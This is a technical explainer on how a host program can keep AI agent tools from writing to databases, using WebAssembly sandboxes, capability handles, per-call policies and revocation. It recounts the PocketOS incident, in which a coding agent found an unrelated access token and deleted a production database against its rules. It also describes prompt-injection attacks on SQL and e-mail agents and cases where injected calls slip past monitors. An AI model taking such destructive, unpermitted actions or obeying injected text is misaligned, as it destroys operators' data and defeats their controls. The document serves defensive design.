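# Read-only database access for AI agents: enforcing a no-write guarantee at the host-function boundary

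## What is read-only database access for an AI agent, and who has to enforce it?

Read-only database access for an AI agent means that a language model can query a database through a tool but cannot change anything stored in it. Companies want it so that staff who don't know SQL, the language of database queries, can ask questions about live business records in plain English. Allowing reads is easy, but blocking everything else is hard because a query about last month's sales and a command that deletes the sales table are both written in SQL and usually sent over the same network connection.

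The agent here is a language model that calls tools, which are pieces of code, in a loop. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, a program runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces its next step. A tool might take a complete SQL statement as its argument, or only a product name and a month.

### The path of a single query

Suppose a user asks whether product A outsold product B in March. The agent replies with a tool call, which is only text and has not yet affected any database. The text goes to the host, the trusted program that runs the tool and holds the database connection. The host runs the tool's code, called the guest, inside a sandbox that the guest cannot reach out of by itself. The host treats the guest as untrusted because the operator may have downloaded it from a stranger or had a model write it.

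The guest can run any calculation inside its sandbox, but to access the sales table it has to call a host function, which the host supplies for reaching anything outside the sandbox. Before the function does its work, a check called the gate lets the call through only if the guest holds the right to make it. If the call passes, the host sends the SQL over its own connection and the database runs it. The host then returns the rows to the guest, which passes them to the agent.

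The guest never touches the database connection. All its requests go through the host-function boundary, so a check there covers every request as long as the guest has no other way out of the sandbox. If a tool instead runs as an ordinary program with the database password in its configuration file, host and guest are one process, and there is no boundary at which to put a check.

Many tools reach agents through an MCP server, a program that offers tools over the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's documents use "host" for the application in which the agent runs, but here it always means the program that runs the tool and holds the database connection.

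### SQL and WebAssembly, briefly

A relational database stores data as rows in tables, and its schema describes those tables and their columns. SELECT reads rows, INSERT, UPDATE and DELETE change them, and CREATE, ALTER and DROP change the schema. "Query" strictly means a statement that returns rows, but people also use it loosely for any statement. This loose usage causes trouble because some statements both return rows and change data.

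A transaction is a group of statements that take effect together or not at all. The client opens it, sends the statements, and ends with either a commit, which makes the changes permanent, or a rollback, which discards them. If the client doesn't open a transaction, PostgreSQL and MySQL by default treat each statement as a separate transaction and commit it as soon as it succeeds, so a stray DELETE is permanent before anyone can review it. Stacked statements are several statements sent in one string, and a check that covers only the beginning of the string misses the rest.

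A role is a database account to which an administrator grants rights, such as the right to read certain tables but not change them. A session lasts as long as its connection stays open. Opening connections is slow, so hosts usually keep a pool of open ones and reuse each for successive calls.

WebAssembly is a format for compiled programs that began in web browsers and now also runs on servers, where it is a convenient sandbox. A module is one compiled program in this format. It works on a linear memory, a single long array of bytes that it addresses by position. If the module tries to access anything beyond the end of the array, the runtime (the part of the host that executes the module) stops it with a trap, an abort that the module cannot catch, and control returns to the host.

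The instruction set contains arithmetic, memory access, jumps and function calls, but no instruction that opens a file or a network socket. To do anything like that, the module needs an import, which is a function that it lists by name and whose code the host supplies before the module starts. If the host supplies no function that opens sockets, the module cannot open one.

In the basic interface, guest and host exchange numbers rather than text. To send SQL, the guest writes it into its linear memory and passes the host its starting position and length. The host has to check both numbers before it uses them to read the text, because they come from an untrusted program. The rules for such exchanges make up the ABI (application binary interface).

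WASI is the standard set of host interfaces for WebAssembly programs outside the browser. WASI's *Security* page describes the model as one without "ambient authority", meaning that a module can perform only the operations that the host explicitly grants. An ordinary Linux or Windows process, by contrast, inherits the permissions of the user who launched it. According to WASI, the limits on a module hold regardless of what the host process may do. A host with full rights over a database can therefore run a module that has no rights over it, provided the sandbox itself has no flaw.

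### What counts as a write

Almost every query changes something on the server. The database writes a log line, loads a page into its cache, or updates its usage statistics. A rule against every effect would forbid reading too, so a read-only rule has to define which effects count as writes, and it helps to sort them into groups.

1. Lasting changes. Rows and schema are the obvious ones. Sequences belong here too: a sequence is a counter that hands out, say, the next order number, and in PostgreSQL a number once drawn stays drawn even if the transaction rolls back. Some engines can also write query output to a file on the database server, and some can pass statements on to a second database over a link.
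2. Changes to session state that later queries inherit. Examples are the active role, the order in which the engine searches schemas for a table name, temporary tables, and the setting that makes new transactions read-only by default. They vanish when the connection closes.
3. Side effects that operators usually tolerate, such as logs, caches and locks.

From here on, "write" means only a lasting change. The other two groups still need some care. Changes to session state are harmless if the host closes the connection after each call. They are much riskier with a connection pool, because one call can alter a setting and the next call, perhaps from another tool, runs under it. If that setting kept transactions read-only, altering it removes a barrier to later writes, even though the alteration is not itself a write. A host therefore has to reset the session between calls or keep the guest from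 altering it.

Locks are a milder case. A SELECT takes a weak lock on its table, so one that runs for an hour can delay a schema change for an hour, with other queries queueing behind the schema change. This isn't a write, but an operator may well still want a time limit on queries.

### What the guarantee promises

The no-write guarantee is the claim that no input to the tool can cause a write. Formally, let L(s) be the lasting part of a state s, meaning the database and the server files and other systems reachable through it. If no other client is making changes, the guarantee holds when, for every starting state s and every series of inputs x, running the tool on x produces a state s′ with L(s′) = L(s). In practice other clients do make changes, so L(s′) is instead compared with what it would have been if the tool's requests had never arrived. If the guest is untrusted, "every input" must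 include every program the guest could be.

A no-write guarantee must hold for every call, so a single counterexample refutes it. A thousand harmless test queries support only the much weaker claim that the agent rarely writes. Session state matters because the guarantee covers series of calls as well as single calls.

A read-only guarantee does not prevent leaks. Whatever the tool reads goes into the model's input, and the agent can then send it anywhere its other tools can reach. A Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) discusses what the software developer Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker who controls one piece of the content can use it to make the agent send out the private data. A read-only query tool on a customer database provides the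 private data, and it also provides untrusted content if customers can enter text into the tables. An e-mail tool in the same session provides the means of communication.

The guarantee also does not prevent a badly built query from exhausting the server, or make the agent's answers correct. It covers only one tool, not what the agent can do by other routes, as one company found out in April 2026.

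### A mistaken agent, a misled agent and a malicious tool

An agent can write to a database by mistake, even when no attacker is involved. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an assistant with full command-line access might inadvertently delete a large number of files. Similarly, an agent asked to investigate duplicate customer records might merge or delete them without being asked.

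An agent can also write to a database because someone has misled it. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in content that a model will process. This works because models cannot reliably tell an operator's instructions from other text that looks like instructions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an SQL agent with access to several databases and a Python interpreter. The agent picks the tables, writes a query, looks at the result, and revises and reruns the query until it judges the answer sufficient. The attacker may control the user's question or, potentially, the content of the database. For example, a customer could put instructions in a delivery-notes field. The attacker may aim, among other things, to extract, modify or destroy data, run code in the Python interpreter, or overload the server.

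The case study goes through four designs:

- In the naive one the agent has complete access to the database and runs whatever Python it likes, behind filters that are themselves open to attack.
- In a plan-then-execute design the model writes its query and its analysis code and never sees the rows. Injected text in the database then has no model to act on, but the agent can no longer look at a result and notice that it needs another query. A hostile question from the user still gets through.
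- A sandbox around the Python interpreter contains the damage that harmful code can do, though information can still leak through the analysis and the charts.
- Asking the user to approve each step does not scale with the number of queries, and automatic guardrails make errors in both directions.

Most of this concerns what reaches the model, or what Python may do afterwards, and does not stop a DELETE that the model has written. For that, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point to the access rights that can be configured in the database. They consider the query step less in need of a sandbox because SQL is a specialised language and "minimizes execution threats". That is fair as a remark about running arbitrary code, but it seems to understate the risk of writes, since SQL is designed to delete rows as well as read them.

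Their guiding principle is that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action. This principle is more useful here than any of the designs. A query tool with a no-write guarantee satisfies it for data integrity, and restricts the agent less than plan-then-execute does, because the agent can keep reading rows and improving its queries. The guarantee does not satisfy the principle for confidentiality.

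The tool code can also be malicious. Even if the agent passes harmless arguments ("product A, March"), the guest can ignore them and call host functions in whatever order, and with whatever bytes, its author chose. A correctly written filter inside the tool could stop a mistaken or misled agent, but it is useless against a hostile guest because the attacker wrote the filter. The check therefore has to be outside the guest. A gate designed for a hostile guest doesn't have to distinguish between these threats.

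### Where to put the rule

An operator who wants the tool to read but not write can set that rule in the prompt, in a label on the tool, in the host, or in the database.

#### The prompt

Writing "never modify data" into the model's instructions is easy and probably prevents a fair number of mistakes. But it only works if the model follows the instruction, which is not certain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues class prompt engineering as a heuristic defence, meaning that it provides some protection but no guarantees.

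PocketOS, a small company whose software handles bookings for car-rental firms, had such instructions in place on Friday 24 April 2026. According to its founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a coding agent (the Cursor editor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6) was doing a routine task in the staging environment, the company's test set-up, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The agent needed an access token to do that, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. The company had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed every other operation in Railway's programming interface, including deletion. One request deleted the production database and the backups on the same volume in nine seconds.

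The deletion went against both Cursor's own system rules and the project's rules, and Crane concludes that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing". When he asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the rules it had broken, which the press called a confession. That text is weak evidence of why the deletion happened, since a model can compose a plausible account of any transcript after the event. But it does quote one of the rules, which forbade destructive *git* commands (git is a system for managing versions of code) unless the user asked for them. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, so the rule's wording did not cover it. Any human colleague would have understood the rule's intent, but a guarantee should not depend on that understanding.

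The company got its data back. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, reports a full recovery, and Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* adds that the founder later confirmed it. Techzine's statement that the last months' data could not be fully recovered conflicts with these accounts. Crane's own post, which mentions a three-month-old backup, dates from before the recovery.

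Crane writes that Railway's tokens cannot be limited at all. Abdelwahab replies that tokens limited to a single workspace or project existed, but concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious and made it easiest to create one with more access than the work required. As he describes them, though, the narrower tokens restrict where a token works, not which operations it allows there. Only the separate route for third-party apps offers granular permissions. A token limited to the production project might therefore still have deleted the volume. Railway has since changed its interface so that all deletions can be reversed for 48 hours, which makes a bad deletion recoverable but does not prevent it.

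PocketOS shows the danger of relying on the prompt, but the failure was not in a query tool. The agent sent no SQL and instead used an infrastructure token to remove the disk that held the database. Neither a flawless gate in a query tool nor the database's own permissions would have stopped it. An agent that can run shell commands and read the disk it works on can reach the data through routes that no query tool controls, and the operator has to close those separately.

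#### A label on the tool

Since the March 2025 revision of MCP, a tool's description can include a marker named readOnlyHint, which the MCP schema defines as meaning, when true, that the tool does not modify its environment. The default is false, so a client should assume that an unlabelled tool may write. The protocol's current version is dated 28 July 2026, and the Agentic AI Foundation describes it as final in guidance for teams that run MCP servers. The schema, whose examples use that version number, still states that all these markers are hints, that none is guaranteed to describe the tool faithfully, and that clients should never decide whether to use a tool based on markers from untrusted servers.

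A server can claim to be read-only "and delete your files anyway", as Model Context Protocol puts it. During the review of the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it knows it cannot trust. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, thought clients should ignore all such flags from untrusted servers. The compromise was to call every flag a hint and let each client decide how much weight to give it.

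A false label can do more harm than no label. Clients typically skip the confirmation dialog for a tool marked with readOnlyHint, so a falsely labelled tool avoids a check that an unlabelled one would have faced. The label is useful where the operator runs the server and can vouch for it, either as an aid to users or as one of several inputs to a policy engine. Model Context Protocol proposes a test for new markers that also settles where read-only access must be enforced. If a marker's usefulness depends on its being true, a contract is needed, and contracts belong in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

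#### The database and the host

The database engine has an advantage over the rest of the chain because it executes the statement, so it can determine which tables the statement touches and what the functions in it do. With a role that has no right to change anything, or a transaction opened as read-only, it can reject most writes regardless of the prompt or who wrote the tool. It has much less information about who is asking. If several tools share one account, the engine treats them as one client and has to give the tool that only reads the same rights as the tool that updates orders. Commenting on the PocketOS case in ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Aaron Rose of the security company Check Point recommends giving each agent its own account with the least privilege it can work with, which would solve much of this problem at the database.

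The host is in roughly the opposite position. It can identify which guest is calling, because it started that guest, and it decides which functions the guest can call. It can give a tool a function that reads and leave out any that writes. It also keeps the credential on its own side of the boundary. A guest without a file import cannot search the disk for a token, and without a network import it could not use one if it found it. But the host cannot interpret SQL as the database engine does. It receives each statement as text, and whether that text will change anything can depend on functions and settings inside the database that the host cannot see. So the host cannot rely on spotting dangerous statements before it passes SQL through, and the database cannot compensate for a host that gives the guest a more powerful connection than it needs.

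## How does a host let a tool read and keep it from writing?

A host can leave functions that write out of the guest's sandbox. It can also give the guest numbered references and record in its own table what each one permits, or check a policy every time the guest calls. Most hosts combine these methods, but if the guest can send its own SQL, they can't prevent writes without help from the database.

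Take a company that runs two tools on one host. The sales-report tool answers questions such as whether product A outsold product B in March, and it should never change anything. The stock-correction tool adjusts the inventory after someone has counted the shelves, so it has to write. The host has three functions for them:

```
db_open_read(name_ptr: i32, name_len: i32) -> i32
db_query(handle: i32, sql_ptr: i32, sql_len: i32, out_ptr: i32, out_cap: i32) -> i32
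db_exec(handle: i32, sql_ptr: i32, sql_len: i32) -> i32
```

Every parameter and result is a 32-bit integer (i32). Each string takes two, one for its position in the guest's linear memory and one for its length. The name the guest passes to db_open_read is a label such as "sales", and the host looks up the server address and password itself. The function returns a handle, a number the guest passes to the other two functions. The guest also passes db_query the position in its memory where the host should put the rows, and the space available there. db_exec returns the number of rows changed.

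### Leaving the write function out

The compiled sales-report module lists two imports, db_open_read and db_query. The runtime connects them to the host's functions before the module starts, in a step called instantiation. If the module also listed db_exec and the host had not supplied it, instantiation would fail and none of the module's code would run.

In WASI P2, the second version of WASI, a component is a module packaged with a typed description of its interface. Files, network and clocks are separate imports of the component. The binary includes the import list, so an operator can read it before running anything and reject, for example, a downloaded sales-report tool that imports db_exec.

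This adds no run-time overhead, since there is no call to check. However, an import is all or nothing and lasts as long as the instance. The stock-correction tool needs db_exec, but once the host has supplied that function, the import alone cannot limit the tool to the inventory database or to the next ten minutes. The host could provide a separate function for each case, but the number of functions grows quickly.

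The host also has to keep a separate list of functions for each tool. If a developer saves work by registering all three functions for every guest, the sales-report tool gets db_exec by accident. Some runtimes have an option to fill missing imports with stubs that trap when called. The guest then starts normally instead of failing at instantiation, and it traps only if it calls a missing function.

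### Why "query" does not mean "read"

Withholding db_exec alone does not prevent writes, because db_query passes any text it is given to the database. If the guest sends a DELETE statement through db_query, the database deletes the rows and the host returns an empty result. The database receives the statement without the name of the host function that sent it.

Database interfaces often provide two functions, called something like "query" and "execute". In most of them, "query" returns rows and "execute" returns a count. Reads usually go through the first and writes through the second, but a statement can change rows and also return them, so "query" can write too.

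*wasi-sql*, a proposed standard SQL interface for WebAssembly, is in Phase 1, the feature-proposal stage. It puts `query` and `exec` in one interface named `readwrite`, so a host has no separate read-only interface to grant. The comments describe `exec` as being for modifying data and `query` as "optimized for querying data", a performance hint that lets an implementation use indexes, for example. Nothing in the draft requires `query` to reject a DELETE. Both functions take the same type of argument, a statement that the guest prepares from a string and a list of parameters.

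A host that implements the draft could still examine the string. Omnia, a WebAssembly runtime that ships a version of the draft, does not do this when the guest prepares a statement. Its prepare function stores the text and parameters unchanged and returns a handle to them. One feature of the draft is useful here: the guest opens a connection by name, so the host can withhold the address and password from it.

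Spin, a framework for WebAssembly applications, divides the operations in a similar way. Its *Relational Database Storage* page says that query and execute both run the specified statement, but query returns rows and execute returns the number of rows modified. The page's Go example sends an INSERT and then a SELECT through a method named Query. Because the Go library wraps Spin's interface in the language's usual database functions, the example doesn't show which host function carries the INSERT, but it does show that the documentation doesn't treat Query as read-only. Spin's Rust examples use execute for a deletion, but this is a convention that the programmer follows.

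Spin's permissions also don't distinguish reading from writing. By default, a component cannot connect to any database, and the developer allows connections to a server by listing its host and port. The component then supplies the connection address. The page's Python example includes the user name and password in this address, and its JavaScript example uses the root account with no password. What the component can do to the data therefore depends on the account, which it chooses from whatever credentials it has.

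Some hosts separate their query and execute functions by whether a statement returns data, so granting a tool only the query function doesn't prevent it from writing. Hypermode's documentation for Modus, its framework for WebAssembly functions, is the most explicit. It says that Execute is for operations that return no data, and that developers can use Query for inserts, updates and deletes that do return some. The documentation of Tarmac, another WebAssembly host, on pkg.go.dev also describes Exec as the function for statements that return no rows.

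A host can make withholding the write function effective again by no longer accepting SQL from the guest. Instead of db_query, it could supply monthly_sales(product, month), which runs a fixed SELECT written by the operator. The guest provides only the two values, and the host passes them to the database as parameters, separately from the statement, so the database never interprets them as SQL. The guest then cannot write unless the fixed SELECT itself has a side effect.

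A fixed set of host functions works well for a tool with five known questions, but poorly for an agent that staff use because nobody knew the questions in advance. If someone asks for sales by region and the host has no function for it, a developer has to add one. The agent also can't refine its query after seeing a result. Operators who want it to do that have to accept free-form SQL at the boundary.

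### A table of handles

A host can use a handle table to record what a guest may do with each resource the guest has opened. When the sales-report tool calls db_open_read with the name "sales", the host connects to the database and adds an entry to the table, which it keeps in its own memory. The entry holds the connection and its rights, in this case only READ. The guest receives the entry's index, say 1. When it later passes 1 to db_query, the host looks up the entry, checks the rights and uses the connection.

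A hostile guest can pass any integer as an index, so the host keeps a separate table for each guest. If all guests shared one table, a guest could easily guess the index of another guest's entry and use it. With separate tables, if the sales-report tool passes 2, the host finds nothing at 2 in that tool's table, even if the stock-correction tool has an entry 2 in its own.

The idea is much older than WebAssembly. KeyKOS, an operating system that ran commercial applications from 1983, stored its capabilities, called keys, separately from programs' data. *Security in KeyKOS* (Rajunas, Hardy and colleagues) explains that a program never handles a key. It refers to one by its slot number, and the kernel interprets the request. The first version of WASI, P1, treats files similarly. Any module can import the function that reads from a file, but can use it only on the file descriptors that the runtime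 gave the module at startup.

The example host uses the same method for the stock-correction tool. Before that tool starts, the host adds an entry to its table for the inventory database, with READ and WRITE rights. The tool can then correct the stock, and the host doesn't need to offer a function that opens a database for writing.

Omnia also keeps its connections in a table and deletes the entry when the guest drops the connection. But the entry wraps the connection without listing any rights, and the interface lets the guest pass the same connection to both `query` and `exec`. The handle stops the guest from using connections it has not opened, but it is not a full capability because it does not limit what the guest does with the connections it has.

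The following pseudocode is the gate for the sales-report tool. It leaves out the code that copies text from the guest's memory and checks positions and lengths.

```
held  = {db_open_read, db_query}        # the operator's choice for this guest
table = {}                              # handle -> (conn, rights, live)

gate(fn, handle, right):
    if fn not in held:                  refuse
    entry = table.get(handle)
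    if entry is none or not entry.live: refuse
    if right not in entry.rights:       refuse
    return entry.conn

db_open_read(name):
    if db_open_read not in held:        refuse
    return table.add(connect(name), rights={READ}, live=true)

db_query(handle, sql):
    return gate(db_query, handle, READ).run(sql)

db_exec(handle, sql):
    return gate(db_exec, handle, WRITE).run(sql)
```

The gate can refuse a call by trapping or by returning an error code. Suppose a developer mistakenly registers db_exec for every guest, and the sales-report tool calls it with handle 1. The gate refuses because db_exec is not in the held set. Even if someone had also added db_exec to the held set, the gate would still refuse because entry 1 has no WRITE right.

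Suppose the tool calls db_query with handle 1 and a DELETE statement. The function is in the held set, and the entry is live and has the READ right, so the gate lets the call through. Whether the database deletes the rows depends on the account that connect(name) logs in with.

The first test in the gate has a formal counterpart. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, defines several runtime monitors for agents and uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to check by machine what they guarantee. The simplest, the capability monitor, has as its state a set C of the tools that the agent currently holds. It decides a call to tool t with arguments args as follows:

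decide(C, t, args) = Allowed if t ∈ C, and Denied otherwise.

A call is allowed if and only if its tool is in the held set. For the gate in this example, read "host function" where Dongol has "tool". The handle table adds conditions on the handle h. If H is the table and need(f) is the right that function f requires, then

allowed(f, h, args) ⇔ f ∈ C, H has a live entry for h, and need(f) ∈ rights(H(h)).

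The arguments appear only on the left of both rules, so the gate returns the same result for every SQL string. If it allows one SELECT through db_query, it allows every other statement too, including writes. The no-write guarantee must hold for all inputs, so this gate cannot establish it for a host function that accepts arbitrary SQL.

Dongol's theorems don't fill the gap because they cover leaks and explicitly exclude hijacking, where injected text makes an agent act without revealing anything. An unwanted DELETE is usually a case of hijacking. The model also reduces the result of a call to "ok" or "fail", whereas a database query returns rows that depend on the statement. The rule itself still applies, along with an assumption called complete mediation, which requires that the agent, or here the guest, have no route to the resource that bypasses the check.

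A handle table takes more work to maintain than a list of imports. If guests never close the connections they open, the host runs out. If the host reuses index 1 after closing an entry, an old copy of that index in the guest's memory now refers to a different database. Hosts avoid this by never reusing an index, or by attaching a counter that changes with each reuse.

### A policy on every call

A policy can take the arguments into account. The host passes the function's name, its arguments and the current state to a set of rules, which return a decision. For the sales-report tool, a rule could limit the number of queries per session, allow queries only on the "sales" database, or require a person's approval before the first query on payroll tables.

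*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a runtime built around such a policy. Each rule has conditions on the tool's name, its arguments and the runtime's state, and one of three outcomes: allow, deny or prompt, which means the host must confirm the call. Agentao first denies anything on a fixed list of unsafe actions, then applies the restrictions for the current run, and then the host's general rules, so that a broad permission cannot override a specific ban. If no rule matches, it asks for confirmation when the tool's metadata requires it and otherwise allows the call.

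Someone has to write these rules and keep them up to date, and Agentao usually allows whatever no rule covers. The rules are also only as reliable as the information they check. One of Agentao's example workflows answers customer-support tickets, and its policy sends a reply automatically if the model supplies a "confidence" argument of at least 0.9. A model misled by a customer's message can write 0.95 as easily as 0.5, so the threshold holds back replies the model reports being unsure about but does not stop an attack.

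Checking the right arguments can still prevent attacks that a held set allows. In one of Dongol's small test cases, a user, Alice, approves a reply, and her approval permits the next use of the Send tool with any arguments. An attacker's e-mail makes the model send Alice's private data before the planned reply. The injected call uses up the approval, so the attacker gets the data and the monitor blocks Alice's own message. In the next test case, Alice approves the exact arguments, and the injected call goes through only if it would send exactly the reply she approved. Even then, an attacker who can see when messages are sent can learn whether the private data equals the reply.

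A database host can keep a list of permitted SQL statements and approve only calls that match one exactly. This is as safe and as inflexible as the fixed monthly_sales function. Under a looser policy, the host has to judge from the text of an unfamiliar statement whether it writes to the database, and the text doesn't always show this.

Long before AI agents, Rajunas and colleagues objected to this whole approach. People often suggested repairing capability systems by adding a security field to every capability and checking it on each access. Rajunas and colleagues considered this a poor idea because central checks slow the system down and mix policy with mechanism, and because the objects that the policy is about "do not exist in any recognizable form" at the level where the kernel handles capabilities. The speed objection hardly applies here, since looking up an entry takes far less time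 than a round trip to a database. The last objection applies very well to SQL, because at the host-function boundary there are no tables or rows, only a string that may contain the word "sales".

### Rights that the host enforces and flags that the tool declares

Besides its rules, Agentao has a read-only mode. Each tool's metadata marks whether it is read-only, and in this mode the runtime denies every tool not marked read-only. It checks the marking before any other rule except the fixed list of unsafe actions. This is stronger than MCP's readOnlyHint, which each client may use or ignore, because Agentao always enforces the marking in this mode and nothing the model writes can turn the check off.

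The flag only describes the tool. If the supplier of the stock-correction tool marks it read-only, by mistake or on purpose, it passes the check in read-only mode. If no other rule matches and the tool does not require confirmation, Agentao allows the call and the tool changes the inventory. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that the system's effectiveness depends on correct tool metadata, among other things, and that descriptions can be incomplete, out of date or manipulated. They report no measurements of how accurately the system enforces permissions.

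With a handle table, the operator decides which entries a guest tool gets, and the tool has exactly the rights in those entries. How the tool describes itself doesn't change those rights, even if it falsely claims to be read-only.

But a right in the host's own table can also be only a label. Entry 1 lists READ for a connection, but if the account behind that connection may delete rows, db_query will delete them when the guest sends SQL that does so. The gate enforces the entry for db_exec by blocking the call when WRITE is missing, but for db_query the entry is accurate only if something else prevents writes.

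### Deriving a weaker capability

Sometimes a guest should pass on less access than it has. The stock-correction tool, which may write to the inventory, might use a helper from another supplier to draw a chart of stock levels. The helper should get a handle that only reads. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation, and with a handle table it takes one more host function. The guest names one of its handles h and the set of rights to keep, and the host puts a new entry h′ in the helper's table with

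rights(h′) = rights(h) ∩ keep.

The intersection contains only rights that were already in rights(h), so the guest can request any set without gaining a right. The host has to compute the intersection because the guest has only a number, and changing that number does not change the rights behind it.

Restricting one handle to reads may not be enough if the guest can use it to obtain others that allow writes. KeyKOS had this problem with its nodes, blocks of 16 slots that each hold a key. A key in one node could lead to another node, so programs could build large trees of nodes. A plain node key let a program read and replace the keys in a node's slots. A fetch key only let it read them, but if one of those slots held a plain node key, the program could fetch that key and use it to change the node it led to. Rajunas and colleagues therefore describe the fetch key as too strong for read-only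 access to a compound object.

KeyKOS solved this with the sense key. A program can also fetch keys from a node's slots through a sense key, but the kernel returns the weakest version of each one. A plain node key comes back as a sense key to the same node, and a read-write key to a page of data comes back as a read-only key. The restriction carries over at each step, so nothing the program reaches by fetching lets it write. This property is called transitive read-only access. EROS, a later operating system based on KeyKOS, made the same behaviour an attribute named "weak". Anything a program fetches through a weak capability becomes read-only and weak as well.

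People sometimes want a read-only restriction that is not transitive. In *Sharing Tahoe file system directories?*, Hardy (2008) replies to Jed Donnelley, who argues for directories that are read-only at the top level alone. Donnelley imagines managing a project through a shared directory whose list of contents only he can change, while his colleagues can write to the items he has shared for writing. Hardy, who worked on KeyKOS, adds that the system's non-transitive read-only key was seldom used but had at least one important purpose. Programs of one kind shared a node of approved keys, and they would no longer have been isolated from one another if they had been able to write to it.

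A no-write guarantee requires the transitive form. In the sales-report example, a developer might add a function that takes a handle and opens a second database linked to the first. If that function gave its entries READ and WRITE by default, a guest with one read-only handle could use it to get a writable one. To prevent this, whatever a guest obtains through a handle h must get at most the rights of h. The host can apply this rule to every function that returns a handle, but not inside the database, where a SELECT may call a stored function that runs with its creator's rights.

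### Taking access back

A tool can keep its access long after the step that required it. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies this problem in coding agents and presents PORTICO, a monitor that withdraws temporary access once the reason for it has gone. In the running example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one source file and briefly needs to edit a second. It requests access, and PORTICO checks the request against a contract that someone wrote for the task. If the contract allows it, PORTICO issues handles for that file, each tied to the task, the type of access and an epoch that identifies when the grant is valid. When the tests pass, PORTICO closes the grant. The agent may still have the file's name and the old handle, but the handle no longer works.

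PORTICO opens or closes a grant only in response to an event from a trusted source, such as the result of a test the monitor launched or an approval from an authenticated person. If the model writes that it has completed a subgoal, PORTICO records the text but doesn't change the grant.

Santos-Grueiro compares PORTICO with a version that issues the same grants at the same moments but never withdraws them. In ten runs where the agent tried to reread a file after the grant had closed, PORTICO rejected every attempt and the other version permitted them all. In six scripted cases with a late write, PORTICO executed none of the writes and the other version executed them all. The result was the same in six further cases where a live model was told to reuse its old handle.

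These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never revokes a handle keeps accepting it. Santos-Grueiro describes the scripted write test as a check that the protocol works as specified. The drop in completed runs is more informative. On a set of small coding tasks, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permitted resources. In supplementary runs on real code repositories, it completed 31 of 42, while the version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts closed access too early or provided no trusted way to reopen it, and some models did not request a new grant.

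Revocation is easy to add to the handle table in the sales-report example. The host sets "live" to false, and the gate then rejects the handle even if the guest has kept copies of the number. If a tool answers one question at a time, it is even simpler for the host to discard the guest and its whole table after every call, so that no handle can be used for a later question.

Dongol's capability monitor can also shrink the held set, C, by removing a fixed set of tools as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. For an agent that both corrects stock and reads customers' delivery notes, the operator could have the host withdraw db_exec before it returns the first note. The order matters because, in Dongol's test cases, a plan that reads the untrusted e-mail before locking the dangerous tool leaves a gap in which an injected call can succeed. The drawback of withdrawal is that an agent that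 has to correct stock based on those notes can no longer do so.

Databases also raise a timing problem. If the host revokes a handle after the gate checks it but before the effect occurs, the call still goes ahead. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires the monitor either to process requests and revocations strictly in order or to recheck the handle immediately before the effect. Santos-Grueiro also lists databases among the systems on which nobody has yet tested PORTICO.

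Changes made in a database transaction become permanent at commit, which may come many statements after the host first checks the tool's handle. If the operator revokes the stock-correction tool's handle partway through, the host should check the handle again when the guest asks to commit, and roll the transaction back if it has been revoked. For a single statement outside a transaction, the host has no later chance to check. It can ask the database to cancel the statement, but the request may arrive too late.

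## What happens when the tool attempts a write?

The result depends on where the host refuses the call. It can refuse to start the tool, return an error code to the tool, or abort the tool with a trap. All three stop the forbidden call, but none undoes anything the tool did earlier.

Suppose the sales-report tool contains a call to db_exec that passes handle 1 and a statement that changes a sales figure. The supplier may have included the call by mistake or on purpose. Handle 1 has only the READ right, and the host runs the tool in Wasmtime, a WebAssembly runtime written in Rust.

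### Refusal before the tool starts

The runtime matches a module's imports right after it validates the binary, according to WAT Docs' *Execution Model*, an unofficial guide to WebAssembly. If the host hasn't supplied db_exec, the tool fails at that point, so there is no open query to cancel or transaction to roll back. The operator finds out when installing the tool, before any user asks a question.

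The runtime compares names and types in the import list and doesn't examine what the code would do. A tool that imports db_exec only because a shared library mentions it therefore fails too, even if it would never make the call. The supplier then has to rebuild the tool without that import, but the check mostly helps the operator because it catches forbidden calls that a test run might never reach.

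However, instantiation can run guest code. A module may name a start function, which the runtime calls as the last step of instantiation, and Wasmtime's *func.rs* includes an example in which the start function calls a host function. The host therefore needs its gate and handle table in place before it instantiates the tool. Otherwise, the start function could call db_exec without those restrictions.

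### An error code that the guest can read

If a developer registers db_exec by mistake, the tool starts, but the gate refuses its call to db_exec. The host can then return −1 as an error code, because db_exec normally returns the number of rows changed, which is never negative.

The guest keeps running after the write is refused, and its code determines how it handles the refusal. A well-written tool skips the write and still reports the sales. A careless one might treat any nonzero result as success and report to the agent that it has corrected the figure. The database is unchanged in both cases, but in the second the user gets a false answer.

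If the host returns a different error code for each reason the gate refuses a write, such as a revoked handle or a missing WRITE right, developers can debug the tool more easily, but a hostile guest can also find out which of its handles work. The host can instead return −1 every time and record the exact reason in its log.

### How a trap ends the guest

W3C's *Overview* (2021), part of the WebAssembly specification, confirms that guest code cannot handle a trap. A host function can cause one deliberately. In Wasmtime, a host function returns either success or an error, and returning an error has the same effect as a trap. Wasmtime's *traphandlers.rs* shows the steps:

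1. The gate refuses the call, and db_exec returns an error instead of a row count.
2. Wasmtime stores the error in a record for the current call into the guest. It then passes a reserved value back across the boundary to signal the failure.
3. Machine code that Wasmtime generated around the call tests for this value and immediately calls the runtime again. The tool's author cannot leave this test out, because Wasmtime's compiler adds it.
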